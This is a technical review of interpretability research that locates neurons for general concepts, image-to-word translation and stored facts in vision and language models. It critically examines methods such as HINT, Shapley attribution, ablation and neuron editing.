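In a language model, it is hard to tell a neuron for a fact from a neuron for the answer word. Image classifiers avoid this difficulty when the concept isn't one of the possible answers. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, many of them as specific as Husky or Persian cat, and no label marks both as animals. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) looked for neurons for such general categories in networks trained on ImageNet. They took the categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings in which a Husky is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and so on up through mammal and vertebrate to animal.

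### From image regions to a neuron's score

HINT, short for Hierarchical Neuron Concept Explainer, scores the channels of one convolutional layer in three steps.

The first step uses gradients to choose parts of the image. For a photograph of a Husky, the method computes the gradient of the network's Husky score with respect to the layer's activations rather than the pixels. The main version averages this gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph. Each location in the layer's grid then has a vector of gradients, one per channel. The method computes the length of each vector and rescales the lengths to run from 0 to 1. Locations at 0.5 or above count as relevant to the concept, and the rest count as background.

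The network has no output for "animal", so there is no animal score to differentiate. Instead, the regions found for Huskies, Persian cats and all the other animal categories serve as examples of "animal". The Husky regions also serve as examples of canine, carnivore, mammal and vertebrate.

In the second step, the researchers train a new linear classifier for each concept, outside the network. Its input is the activations at one location, one number per channel. It learns to separate the concept's regions from those of other concepts and from the background.

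The third step divides the classifier's output among the neurons using Shapley values, a method from game theory that, like Shapley-Shubik, averages what each neuron adds over every order in which the neurons could join. Suppose a "mammal" classifier has only two neurons, A and B. Its confidence that a region shows a mammal is 0.5 with neither neuron, 0.5 with A alone, 0.7 with B alone and 0.9 with both. With two neurons, there are two orders:

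| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 0 | 0.4 |
| B joins first | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.4, the total rise in confidence. Neuron A gets some credit even though it is useless alone, which is why Wang, Lee and Qi prefer Shapley values to the classifier's weights. They estimate the values by sampling random sets of neurons. To leave a neuron out, they replace its activations with random values and retrain the classifier.

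Unlike the standard formula, HINT takes the absolute value of a neuron's average effect on each region before averaging over regions. If neuron A lowers the confidence by 0.2 on a region and neuron B raises it by 0.3, the total change is 0.1, but the neurons score 0.2 and 0.3. The scores therefore don't generally add up to the total change, although Wang, Lee and Qi list that property among the advantages of their method. More importantly, a neuron that provides evidence against a concept can score as highly as one that provides evidence for it.

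HINT uses gradients to choose which regions the classifier learns from, but not to compute the final score. The first step combines all channels into one length, which discards the information about which channel had the large gradient. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless lists HINT under gradient-based attribution, next to the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues. A high score in HINT means that the neuron helps a separate classifier recognise the concept, whereas a knowledge neuron's score estimates an effect on the model's own answer.

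### Neurons 445 and 199

Wang, Lee and Qi examined the ten highest-scoring neurons for each concept in VGG19, a convolutional network. In layer features.30, neuron 445 has the highest score for animal, vertebrate, mammal and carnivore, and also contributes to canine. They conclude that the neuron captures both general and species-specific features, although nobody labelled the general ones.

These results are not independent, because the concepts are nested. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are breeds of dog, and their regions are examples of all five concepts, so a neuron for dog faces would help with every one. Neuron 445 could be such a neuron even though it is also among the top neurons for bird. Because the sign is missing, a neuron that is active on mammals and inactive on birds could score highly for both, as it helps tell them apart.

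Neuron 199 shows the problem even more clearly. It scores highly for both bird and car, and Wang, Lee and Qi call it "multimodal", meaning that it contributes to several concepts. ("Multi-concept" is a clearer name, since "multimodal" usually refers to images and text.) But their supplement describes the neuron as activating on birds' heads and deactivating on the wheels of cars. One would expect a bird neuron to do this if its inactivity helped the classifier identify cars. They also found that the bird classifier highlights car wheels, and attribute this to neurons that the two concepts share, but neuron 199's activity can't be the reason if it is inactive on wheels.

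The concept "mammal" becomes easier to read in deeper layers. Its F1 score rises from 0.04 at layer features.10 to about 0.8 at features.30. This score combines the proportion of mammal regions that the classifier finds with the proportion of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The rise fits the usual view that deeper layers represent more abstract properties. However, training also makes the 1,000 categories easier to separate in deeper layers, so groups of them would probably become easier to separate even if no neuron represented mammals in general.

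The classifier for the most general concept, "whole" (roughly, any complete object), covers 81.9% of the target area on images of animals, 60.4% on plants and 34.0% on people. Wang, Lee and Qi conclude that it can locate all three, but a classifier that learned mostly from animals would produce similar figures.

### Locating objects with some of the neurons

To check the scores, the researchers trained "animal" classifiers on only the highest-scoring neurons of a layer and used them to draw boxes around birds in CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on randomly selected neurons.

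| Proportion of neurons used | VGG16, selected | VGG16, random | ResNet50, selected | ResNet50, random | Inception v3, selected | Inception v3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 4.7% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 65.2% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 55.8% | 34.2% |
| 40% | 61.3% | 60.5% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 52.8% | 48.1% |
| 80% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 80.2% | 76.5% | 56.2% | 53.0% |

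With 10% of the neurons, choosing them by score rather than at random makes a large difference in ResNet50, so the scores identify neurons with useful information. In VGG16, 51 random neurons are enough to locate more than half of the birds, which suggests that the information is spread widely over the layer. Wang, Lee and Qi take the differences to mean that neurons in VGG16 work more independently, while ResNet50 and Inception v3 rely more on combinations of neurons.

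The best specialised localisation method reached 69.3% on VGG16, 73.7% on ResNet50 and 70.7% on Inception v3. HINT beat it only on ResNet50, but the specialised methods had the advantage of further training on the bird photographs. In a comparison on ImageNet that had no random control, HINT's "whole" classifier beat all of them with VGG16 and ResNet50 even when it used 10% of the neurons, and with Inception v3 when it used 80%.

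Accurate bounding boxes are only weak evidence for a concept of "animal". Every photograph in the first test shows a bird, so a classifier that detects birds, or simply whatever stands out from the background, would also pass. A test on another dataset, PASCAL VOC, is better in this respect because it used separate classifiers for "whole", "person", "animal" and "bird". Sets of 20 neurons selected by Shapley value gave better results than sets of 20 selected by largest classifier weight or at random.

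### Reading a concept from a network

A linear classifier trained on a network's activations is usually called a probe. The network does not necessarily use the information that a probe finds. Dhamdhere and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 to explanations based on a simple linear model built in parallel to the original. A hidden unit may influence the two models differently because the correlations in them may differ.

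HINT's experiments come closest to answering this objection with a study of adversarial images, which are photographs with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. Wang, Lee and Qi altered 300 pictures of other things until VGG19 classified them as birds, then applied their bird classifier, which mostly highlighted pointed shapes. They trained another classifier on the highlighted regions, and it located real birds with 64.3% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the original bird classifier. Changes that push the network towards classifying an image as a bird therefore also affect the activations that the bird classifier uses. But the researchers changed the images, not the neurons, so the experiment can't show that the highest-scoring neurons caused the misclassifications.

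Ablating those neurons in VGG19 itself would be a more direct test. Removing neuron 445 and similar neurons should make the network mistake Huskies for teapots or chairs if the neurons help it recognise animals in general, but for Malamutes if they only separate one breed from another. Wang, Lee and Qi report no such ablation.

The grouping also comes from WordNet rather than the network. WordNet determines which regions count as examples of "mammal", and the classifier then looks for the best way to separate them. It might succeed even with meaningless groups. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier with 512 inputs, the number of channels in features.30, can separate more than three quarters of all possible two-way groupings of 1,000 points, unless the points are specially arranged. Groups of ImageNet categories are harder to separate than this, because pictures within a category vary, which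 makes each category many points rather than one. The natural control is to repeat the analysis with arbitrary groups, such as Huskies, teapots and daisies. If "mammal" has a much higher F1 score than such groups, the network's activations reflect something of the hierarchy.

One could also train the "animal" classifier without any birds and test it on birds. If it classified them as animals, that would show it had learned something animals have in common, not just a list of familiar kinds. The localisation test on 200 kinds of bird can't show this, because ImageNet includes birds.

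### Scores based on the network's answer

Conductance and internal influence avoid the first of these problems because they measure how neurons affect the class output of the original network. The researcher then has to work out what the neurons respond to, often by looking at pictures.

In an Inception network, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that some filters had high conductance for images with quite different labels. One highlighted glare and another red regions. Filters in a later layer were more specific, but one that they had selected for meerkats also had high conductance for a titi, a small monkey, and one selected for cheeseburgers had high conductance for a bagel. These filters are general in that several categories depend on them, but the shared feature seems to be a colour, texture or shape, which need not match any category in WordNet.

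In their test of small classifiers, a classifier using the five filters chosen by conductance reached 88.1% accuracy on five unrelated labels, including toaster and meerkat, but only 48.8% on five kinds of water vessel. Guessing would give 20% on either set. The gap could arise because different kinds of boat depend on the same filters, but boats are also harder to tell apart than unrelated things.

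In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) averaged internal influence over all images of a class. They used the results to reduce VGG16 to an "expert" on one class, keeping only the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence in a layer of 4,096 and setting the rest to zero. They measured recall, the proportion of the class's images that the network recognised.

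| Category | Whole network | Neurons selected by influence | Neurons selected by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

The best experts used less than a quarter of the neurons, and as few as 1% could match the whole network. Experts based on activation needed at least half. Part of the improvement over the whole network arises because removing neurons that support other categories leaves less competition, so the network names the remaining category more often. This could easily have caused false alarms, but Leino and colleagues report none. They also chose the number of neurons that gave the best recall, which inflates the absolute figures more than it skews the comparison with activation.

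The same study shows that the choice of output affects which features the most influential channels detect. When the output was the probability of "sports car", the two most influential channels of a middle layer highlighted a wheel and the side of the car, which are features of cars in general. When the output was the difference between "sports car" and "convertible", the most influential channel highlighted the hard top.

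A researcher looking for animal neurons could instead score neurons by their effect on all animal categories together. Suppose the network gives a photograph a 60% probability of showing a Husky, 30% of showing a Malamute, and 10% of showing an object that isn't an animal. Neuron X raises the Husky logit by 1 per unit of activation and lowers the Malamute logit by 2. Neuron Y raises both by 1.

| Output | Gradient for X | Gradient for Y |
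|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of Husky | 1 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds of any animal against any other object | 0 | 1 |

X appears ten times as important as Y when the output is the specific label, but only Y matters for the combined score, so Y is the better candidate for an animal neuron. WordNet would still supply the list of animal categories for the combined score, but the result would describe the network's own decision rather than a separate classifier's.

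### Vision transformers

Several recent studies apply related techniques to other targets in vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods that score pixels or patches. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses patching to select connections between a model's components. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) proposes groups of connected units for visual concepts and ablates them. In transformers, it measures the resulting loss of accuracy rather than the fall in the logit, because layer normalisation can hide changes in the logit that still affect the decision.

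Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored individual neurons with gradients in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*. They first applied the formula of Dai and colleagues to two models with nearly identical structure, ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons for each image. The models differ mainly in their initial training, which used labels for ViT-B-16 but not for MAE-B-16. The distribution of the selected neurons over the 12 layers was almost reversed between the two models, so architecture alone doesn't determine where the method finds important neurons.

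The researchers took this as a reason to select one neuron in every layer and score the whole set, which they call a neuron path. All the chosen neurons move from zero to their actual activations together, so standard integrated-gradients scores would add up to the effect of ablating the whole set. Those scores multiply each activation by that neuron's own average gradient, but the formula that Wang, Liu and colleagues print multiplies it by the sum of all the neurons' gradients:

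$$\Bigl(\sum_n m_n\Bigr)\int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_l}\,d\alpha.$$

Suppose the output is 0.1 times the activation of one neuron, which is 1, and a second neuron has an activation of 9 but no effect on the output. Ablating both lowers the output by 0.1, but the formula gives (1 + 9) × 0.1 = 1. An irrelevant neuron can therefore raise the score by being very active. The reported scores suggest that the researchers used this formula, because the average for one model is 1.0086, and the output is a probability, which can't change by more than 1.

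Their ablation results don't depend on that formula being a good measure. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy when they set one neuron per layer to zero for each image.

| Neurons selected by | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Influence along a path from the input | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
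| Joint score | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |

The joint score finds more influential neurons than the alternatives. In one model, 12 of the 36,864 neurons accounted for a loss of 26.5 points, though the losses in the other three models were much smaller. Doubling the selected neurons raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but this doesn't mean that the models could perform better in practice, because the researchers used each image's correct label to choose the neurons.

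A pruning experiment gives the method less support. The researchers kept five neurons per layer for each category and set all others to zero. Accuracy was 54.1% with neurons selected by the joint score and 53.2% with neurons selected by activation, so the choice of score hardly mattered. In this test too, each image's label determined which neurons were kept.

The most relevant result for general concepts comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues, who counted how often each neuron appeared in the paths for a category's 50 test images, then compared these counts across categories. In their examples, categories with similar counts also tended to be similar in meaning. They did not use WordNet to select the neurons, so this is better evidence than HINT provides that related categories depend on some of the same neurons. But related categories also look alike, and the evidence consists of example categories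 with their most and least similar matches. A stronger test would compare neuron overlap with WordNet distance for all pairs of categories, while controlling for visual similarity.

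## Which neurons turn an image into words?

Many captioning models produce words with a language model that was first trained on text alone. An image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a small trained projection converts each vector into the format the language model expects. The language model then processes the results as if they were tokens. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) looks for the feed-forward neurons that turn this visual input into words.

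The researchers chose a model called LiMBeR because its image encoder and language model had been trained separately. The encoder, BEIT, was trained on images without text, and the language model, GPT-J, was trained on text without images. GPT-J's weights then stayed fixed, and only a single linear projection between the two models was trained on captioned photographs.

### Is the image already in words when it arrives?

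BEIT divides each photograph into 196 patches, so GPT-J receives 196 projected vectors, followed by the words "A picture of". The projection might do all the translating from image to words, in which case a patch showing a horse would arrive as a vector close to GPT-J's embedding of "horse".

Schwettmann and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset with human-written captions and outlines of the objects. They looked up the five tokens closest to each projected patch. For one patch of a snowboarding photograph, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". On CLIPScore, which measures how well a text fits an image, the tokens averaged 19.17, about the same as tokens closest to random vectors (19.22) and below the model's own captions (23.62). The researchers concluded that the translation happens inside the transformer.

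The test shows that the patches don't arrive near the right words in GPT-J's input vocabulary, but they could still resemble language in the model's later processing. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with the vectors that a language model computes for words within sentences. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the image region or something elsewhere in the picture. Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of image tokens passed this fairly lenient test. Only 32% passed with input embeddings, which Schwettmann and colleagues had used, and 24% with the unembedding.

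At the input and in early layers, the image tokens were most similar to text vectors from the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. The projection may therefore map an image to where text about the same thing would be after several layers of the language model. None of the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves combined BEIT with GPT-J, so the original result may still hold for LiMBeR. But it no longer supports a general claim that projected images carry no linguistic meaning.

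The frozen weights also limit the conclusion, because every neuron in GPT-J had its current input and output vectors before the model received its first image. If a neuron now helps turn an image of a horse into the word "horse", the projection must have learned to produce vectors that activate it.

### From a caption word back to the image

To find such neurons, Schwettmann and colleagues had the model write a caption and took the logit of its first noun as the output. They scored every neuron at every image patch with gradient times activation. (The formula they print uses the neuron's value before the nonlinearity. For large positive values this hardly matters, but for a value of −2 the two versions have opposite signs.)

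The score doesn't show what a neuron contributes, so the researchers also decoded each high-scoring neuron through the unembedding. In the earlier notation, they computed $u_w \cdot v_i$ for every word $w$ and listed the ten words with the highest values. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, the list includes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons had a readable list, meaning one with at least seven English words of three or more letters. This filter doesn't use the image, so any match between the words and the image isn't a result of the filtering.

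The words fit the images better than chance, with a CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers shuffled the pairs of neurons and images. But the researchers appear to have kept only the best match among each image's top 100 neurons, so the result doesn't mean that most of those neurons' words fit.

The published lists are mixed. For one photograph, the ten highest-scoring neurons include some that promote words for animals, birds, aircraft, boats, whales and islands. Neuron 15864 in layer 9, which promotes "lihood", "/\*\*" and "Advertisements", is in the top 20 for five of seven sample photographs. It probably helps with captions in general, like the neurons that QRNCA removes from its lists.

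Decoding also leaves out the effect of attention. The decoded words are those a neuron's output vector would promote if it went directly to the unembedding. But a neuron active at an image patch, like one active at "Ireland" in a text prompt, can affect the word's logit only through attention, which transforms its output. The gradient accounts for this indirect path but doesn't identify what content the neuron contributes. This makes the agreement between the decoded words and the gradient more informative, because the researchers calculated each without using the other.

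### Image regions and ablation

Most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. To find out what they respond to, Schwettmann and colleagues arranged each neuron's activations on the 196 patches into a 14 × 14 heatmap, enlarged it, and kept the most active areas. They measured how much these areas overlapped with COCO's object outlines. In all 12 categories tested, the selected neurons matched the object better than random neurons from the same layers.

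A heatmap shows where in an image a neuron is active, but it can match an object's location even if the neuron responds to anything in the foreground. To test for this, the researchers chose 20 neurons for each of ten ImageNet classes and measured their activations on new images from all ten. Each group was most active on its own class, so the groups weren't just general foreground detectors.

They then ablated up to 6,400 neurons per image (1.4% of GPT-J's 458,752 feed-forward neurons) in order of score. The probability of the original noun fell by 80% on average, while ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

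| Neurons ablated | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | a man and his horse |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake | the soldiers on the road |
| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a man in a kayak | the soldiers |
| 6,400 | a tiger | a girl in the water | the soldiers |

The captions remain grammatical, and the first two stay close to the original subject. With 6,400 neurons removed, the model still identifies an animal in the first photograph and water in the second, so other parts of the network must carry that broader information.

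It isn't surprising that so many neurons must be removed before the noun becomes unlikely. For the photograph with the mixed list, the top 20 scores add up to only about 0.15. If the scores are in logit units, as the formula implies, those neurons together raise the odds of the noun by about 17%.

The researchers tested the neurons on the same input they had used to select them, as Dai and colleagues did with BERT, so some fall was to be expected. They also didn't check whether ablating the neurons selected for the dog photograph changes the caption of a cake photograph, so the ablation shows that the neurons matter for the dog caption, but not that they are specific to dogs.

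### Neurons that write the word

*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) scores neurons at the last position before the noun instead of at the image patches. The score, $m_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i)$, is the neuron's direct contribution to the word's logit and needs no gradient.

They applied it to two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, using 1,000 photographs. The top neurons were mostly in the upper layers. For a photograph of a church, LLaVA's top neuron promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", and the next two promote religious words. For the same photograph, the method of Schwettmann and colleagues selected neurons that promote fragments such as "dex" and "igung", or the word "bird".

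Pan and colleagues present this as evidence that their method is more precise. In LLaVA, the promoted words' similarity to the noun, measured by BERTScore, was 0.794, compared with 0.652 for the gradient method. But a neuron can score highly on their measure only if its output vector promotes the noun, so their measure largely guarantees this match. The same applies to their test of whether the neurons are specific, which compares each neuron's contribution to the words it promotes most with its contribution to random words.

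It also partly explains why their lists are more stable. Across five photographs with the same noun, more than 20% of the top 100 neurons were the same in LLaVA, and for most nouns more than 40% were the same in InstructBLIP. With the gradient method, the overlap was mostly below 10% in LLaVA and below 30% in InstructBLIP. The factor $u_w \cdot v_i$ is the same for every photograph, so some of this overlap would occur even if the photographs had nothing in common.

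The two methods find neurons at different stages, much like the query and value neurons of Yu and Ananiadou. A neuron at an image patch can help to recognise a church without promoting the word. If a neuron at the last position promotes "church", it may have no connection to images, since it might do the same after the text "They got married in a". The better evidence from Pan and colleagues is therefore their heatmaps for LLaVA, which show how active neurons selected at the last position are on the image patches. In a photograph of a man in a yellow hat, the neurons for each noun were most active on the matching region. These neurons seem to be active both on the object's patches and when the model is about to name it.

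Pan and colleagues also edited the neurons to replace one noun with another. For each neuron, they added a change $\Delta w$ to the output vector $w$ and used gradient descent to reduce

$$o\,\bigl[(w+\Delta w)\cdot u_{\text{old}} - (w+\Delta w)\cdot u_{\text{new}}\bigr] + \beta\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert,$$

where $o$ is the neuron's activation and $\beta$ sets the penalty for large changes. As printed, this expression has no useful minimum. Both the benefit and the penalty grow in proportion to the size of the change, so either no change is best or a larger one is always better. In the second case, the number of steps determines the result. For a positive activation, the change that helps most points along $u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}}$, which makes the edit very similar to the one Dai and colleagues used on BERT.

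After researchers edited LLaVA to change "cat" to "monkey", it described a white cat in a tree as a white monkey. When they changed "cat" to other nouns, it described "a white food in a tree" and a white iPhone. In another example, the researchers used one photograph to change "bird" to "cat", then tested the model on two others. It called the bird in one of them a cat, and its description of the other, a river without birds, stayed the same.

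In this one example, the edit carries over to a new photograph and does not affect the output for an unrelated one. An edit that changed the word rather than the model's interpretation of the image should also produce this result, because it should follow from pushing the output of any neuron active just before "bird" towards "cat". A text-only prompt would help separate the two explanations. If the edited model also completes "The eagle is a large" with "cat", the edit has changed how the model writes the word "bird".

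### Removing the object from the picture

In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) looked for neurons that depend on one object in a picture. They used MiniGPT-4, which combines an image encoder with the language model Llama-2-7B. For a photograph of a bear, they made a second version, using software to replace the bear with more of the background.

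Their first filter keeps neurons whose activation on at least one image token is higher by more than a threshold when the bear is present. The second keeps those whose gradient times activation for the word also exceeds a threshold. They call this score GradCAM, although they apply it to single neurons instead of making a heat map. Comparing the original with the painted-over image excludes neurons that respond to the rest of the scene, much as comparing with a counterfactual prompt does in a language model. The researchers set both thresholds by hand for each photograph, and the method works only if painting over the object also removes it from the caption.

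They tested 90 photographs, three for each of 30 objects. They added random noise to the selected neurons at the image tokens, then checked whether the caption still named the object. They also added the noise to these neurons for photographs of other objects. They selected the same number of neurons for the two earlier methods.

| Neurons selected by | Captions that no longer name the target object | Captions that no longer name a different object |
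|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues' method | 74.6% | 62.6% |
| Pan and colleagues' method, adapted | 37.2% | 26.5% |
| Two-stage filtering | 77.1% | 30.4% |

The two-stage method has by far the largest gap between the two columns, so its neurons are the most specific. The paper first claims that this method has the best result on both measures, but its figures show that the method of Pan and colleagues did the least damage to other objects. After noise was added, the model described the bear as a dark-haired man on a rocky outcrop, and a giraffe as a mother and baby in a field.

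However, the comparison is unfair to the method of Pan and colleagues. It was designed for the last position, but Sato and Takagi averaged its scores over the image tokens and found that the selected neurons were mostly in the final layer. Noise added there at the image tokens can't affect the caption, because there is no later attention layer to carry it to the words. The low figures in that row may show only that much of the noise couldn't reach the caption.

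The noise was also very large, with a standard deviation of 40, 80 or 120, while the published thresholds for a notable difference in activation range from 0.8 to 2.5. When it was added to neurons chosen by the gradient method, one caption became a long row of the letter R. Extreme values can damage the model even through neurons that normally contribute little, and without a comparison with random neurons, it is unclear how much of the loss came from this effect. The researchers could have run a gentler test by replacing the activations with those from the painted-over picture, which they already had.

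Some of the decoded neurons seem to help spell the word, which is another reason to doubt that they should be called neurons for knowledge. Two of the five published for "pizza" promote the letter "p", and two of the five for "bicycle" promote the fragments "bi" and "cy".

When Sato and Takagi ran all three methods on the same model, the gradient method selected neurons mostly in early layers, two-stage filtering selected them in middle to later layers, and the adapted version of Pan and colleagues' method selected them in the last layer. The layers that seem to turn images into words therefore depend on how a study scores its neurons.

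### Visual, text and multimodal neurons

The term "multimodal neuron" is older than these studies. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) used it for neurons in the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Such a neuron responds both to pictures of something and to its written name in a picture. The first one the team found was a "Spider-Man" neuron. This definition concerns what activates the neuron, and the written name reaches it as part of the image. In the captioning studies, the neuron responds to an image and promotes a word.

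Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, returned to a definition based on activation. They recorded the activations of LLaVA 1.5's 352,256 feed-forward neurons on 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they took the 50 examples with the highest activations and sorted them by whether the neuron was strongly active on several image tokens, several text tokens, both or neither. The table gives the percentage of neurons in LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL 2.5 for which more than 80% of these examples fell into one category.

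| Category | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |

In both models, about 69% of neurons don't fit clearly into any category. Clear visual and text neurons are most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal ones in the later layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first processes images and text separately, then combines them.

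These categories don't take into account the neurons' output vectors or their effect on the caption. A neuron could be active on a picture of doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts" without making the model more likely to write that word. Conversely, a neuron that makes the model more likely to write "horse" in response to a picture of a horse would count as visual if it were active only on image patches. The layers where Xu and colleagues found multimodal neurons therefore can't confirm or contradict the layers where Schwettmann and colleagues found theirs.

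"Unknown" is also a misleading name if the thresholds apply to the scale on which Xu and colleagues display activations, where each neuron's maximum is 10. The category would then consist of neurons that are strongly active on very few tokens at a time, which could easily include a neuron for a single word. The study's only ablation is consistent with some of these neurons being useful. Removing the most clearly unknown neurons, 14.6% of the total, lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

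The researchers had GPT-4o write a short explanation of what each neuron responds to, based on examples that strongly activated it. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text tokens, while segmentation software predicted those on image tokens by marking the regions that fitted the explanation. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.16 for visual neurons, 0.24 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal ones. Some published examples are convincing, such as a neuron for lamps, but the averages are low even for neurons that the method had classified with high confidence. One multimodal neuron responds to both doughnuts and carrots.

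### A matching region and a matching word

When a neuron's heatmap covers the horse and its output vector promotes "horse", the neuron may be translating one into the other. The two observations together are stronger evidence for this than either is alone. A neuron for brown textures might match the region, and one for rural vocabulary might match the word, but few neurons would match both by accident.

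They still don't show that the neuron's activity at the horse leads to the word in the caption. In the studies of Pan and colleagues, the match involves two separate activations of the neuron, one at the image patches and one at the last position. The second might depend on the first, or the model might have recognised the horse by another route and then activated the neuron to write the word.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) address part of this gap in *From Heads to Neurons*, which studies LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their method, HONES, finds the attention heads that matter most for a task by replacing each head's output with the average of the others. It then computes each neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer at the last position, disrupts the important heads one at a time, and ranks neurons by how much their contribution falls. A neuron that promotes "horse" regardless of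 these heads' output scores zero. The researchers report that neurons selected by HONES affect performance more than those selected by earlier rankings on four tasks, including captioning and reading text in images. But the heads may carry information from the question as well as the image, so a high score doesn't prove that a neuron depends on the image.

A more direct test would be to record the neuron's activations on an image of a horse, insert them at the patches of an image of an empty field, and check whether the caption then mentions a horse. Ablation can't replace this test, because a neuron may be necessary for the caption without encoding anything specific to horses. A single neuron may also have too little effect to change the caption, so the test would probably need a group of neurons, with an equally active group from another object as the control.

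LiMBeR left GPT-J's weights unchanged, so neuron 2019 of layer 14 can also be tested on ordinary text. If it is active on passages about horses, the projection has learned to use a neuron that already served that purpose in text. If it is instead active on something else, such as racing or farm work, "horse" is a poor description of it, even though the image region and the word both match.

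## Does a high score show where a fact is stored?

A neuron can help turn a picture of a horse into the word "horse" without storing any fact about horses. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that neurons in language models store facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this the knowledge neuron thesis and attribute it to Dai and colleagues and to Meng and colleagues, who developed a fact-editing method called ROME. According to the thesis, a model recalls facts through its feed-forward weights, much as a key-value memory would, so changing those weights changes the facts it recalls.

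If the single-neuron version of the thesis is right, a handful of feed-forward neurons store the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital. The model would use the same neurons however the question was worded, and editing them to make it answer "Cork" would also change its answers to questions that depend on the capital.

### The same search finds grammar

Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", the word before "horses" must be plural to match it. They hid that word from BERT and scored neurons by their effect on the probability of the correct one. They used 283 combinations of a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and a noun, each in 1,000 sentence frames. Like Dai and colleagues, they adjusted the sharing threshold until the search returned two to five neurons, so the short lists are again partly a result of the settings.

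The search selected neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It selected neuron 2096 in layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of those with "that" and none of the plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the grammatical number of determiners can be localised to two neurons, but they chose these two partly by hand. Their appendix lists another neuron that the search selected for about 90% of the singular combinations. They excluded it because it also scored highly for 3% of the combinations with "these".

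Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular ones. The singular neuron had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Suppressing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely too, although that word can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", as well as the plural nouns it more often precedes. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron follows word co-occurrence and not a rule of grammar. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't rule out a grammatical explanation, since a neuron that promotes words suited to plural nouns would probably promote "scattered" as well.

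To compare grammar with facts, they measured how similar the attribution scores were across prompts, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same pattern every time). The determiner tests scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and selected factual relations between 0.26 and 0.68. Both kinds of neuron were in the top layers. Grammatical number is not a fact like Ireland's capital, so finding a few neurons in the top layers does not show that they store a fact. They could equally reflect how BERT chooses a word for the blank, whatever the reason for the choice.

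Suppressing the neurons had little effect on which determiner BERT chose. In the test with the largest drop, the share of sentences in which it chose the correct determiner fell from 100% to 94.8%. In three other tests, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 22.5% and 47.9% of cases for T5-XL on two datasets, and in 11.3% and 1.7% for GPT-J. Niu and colleagues conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons, but that the rest of the model determines the final output.

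### Synonyms and reversals

ROME changes answers far more reliably. It edits the second matrix of one feed-forward layer by adding a multiple of one new vector to every neuron's output vector, so its success is evidence about layers rather than about a few neurons.

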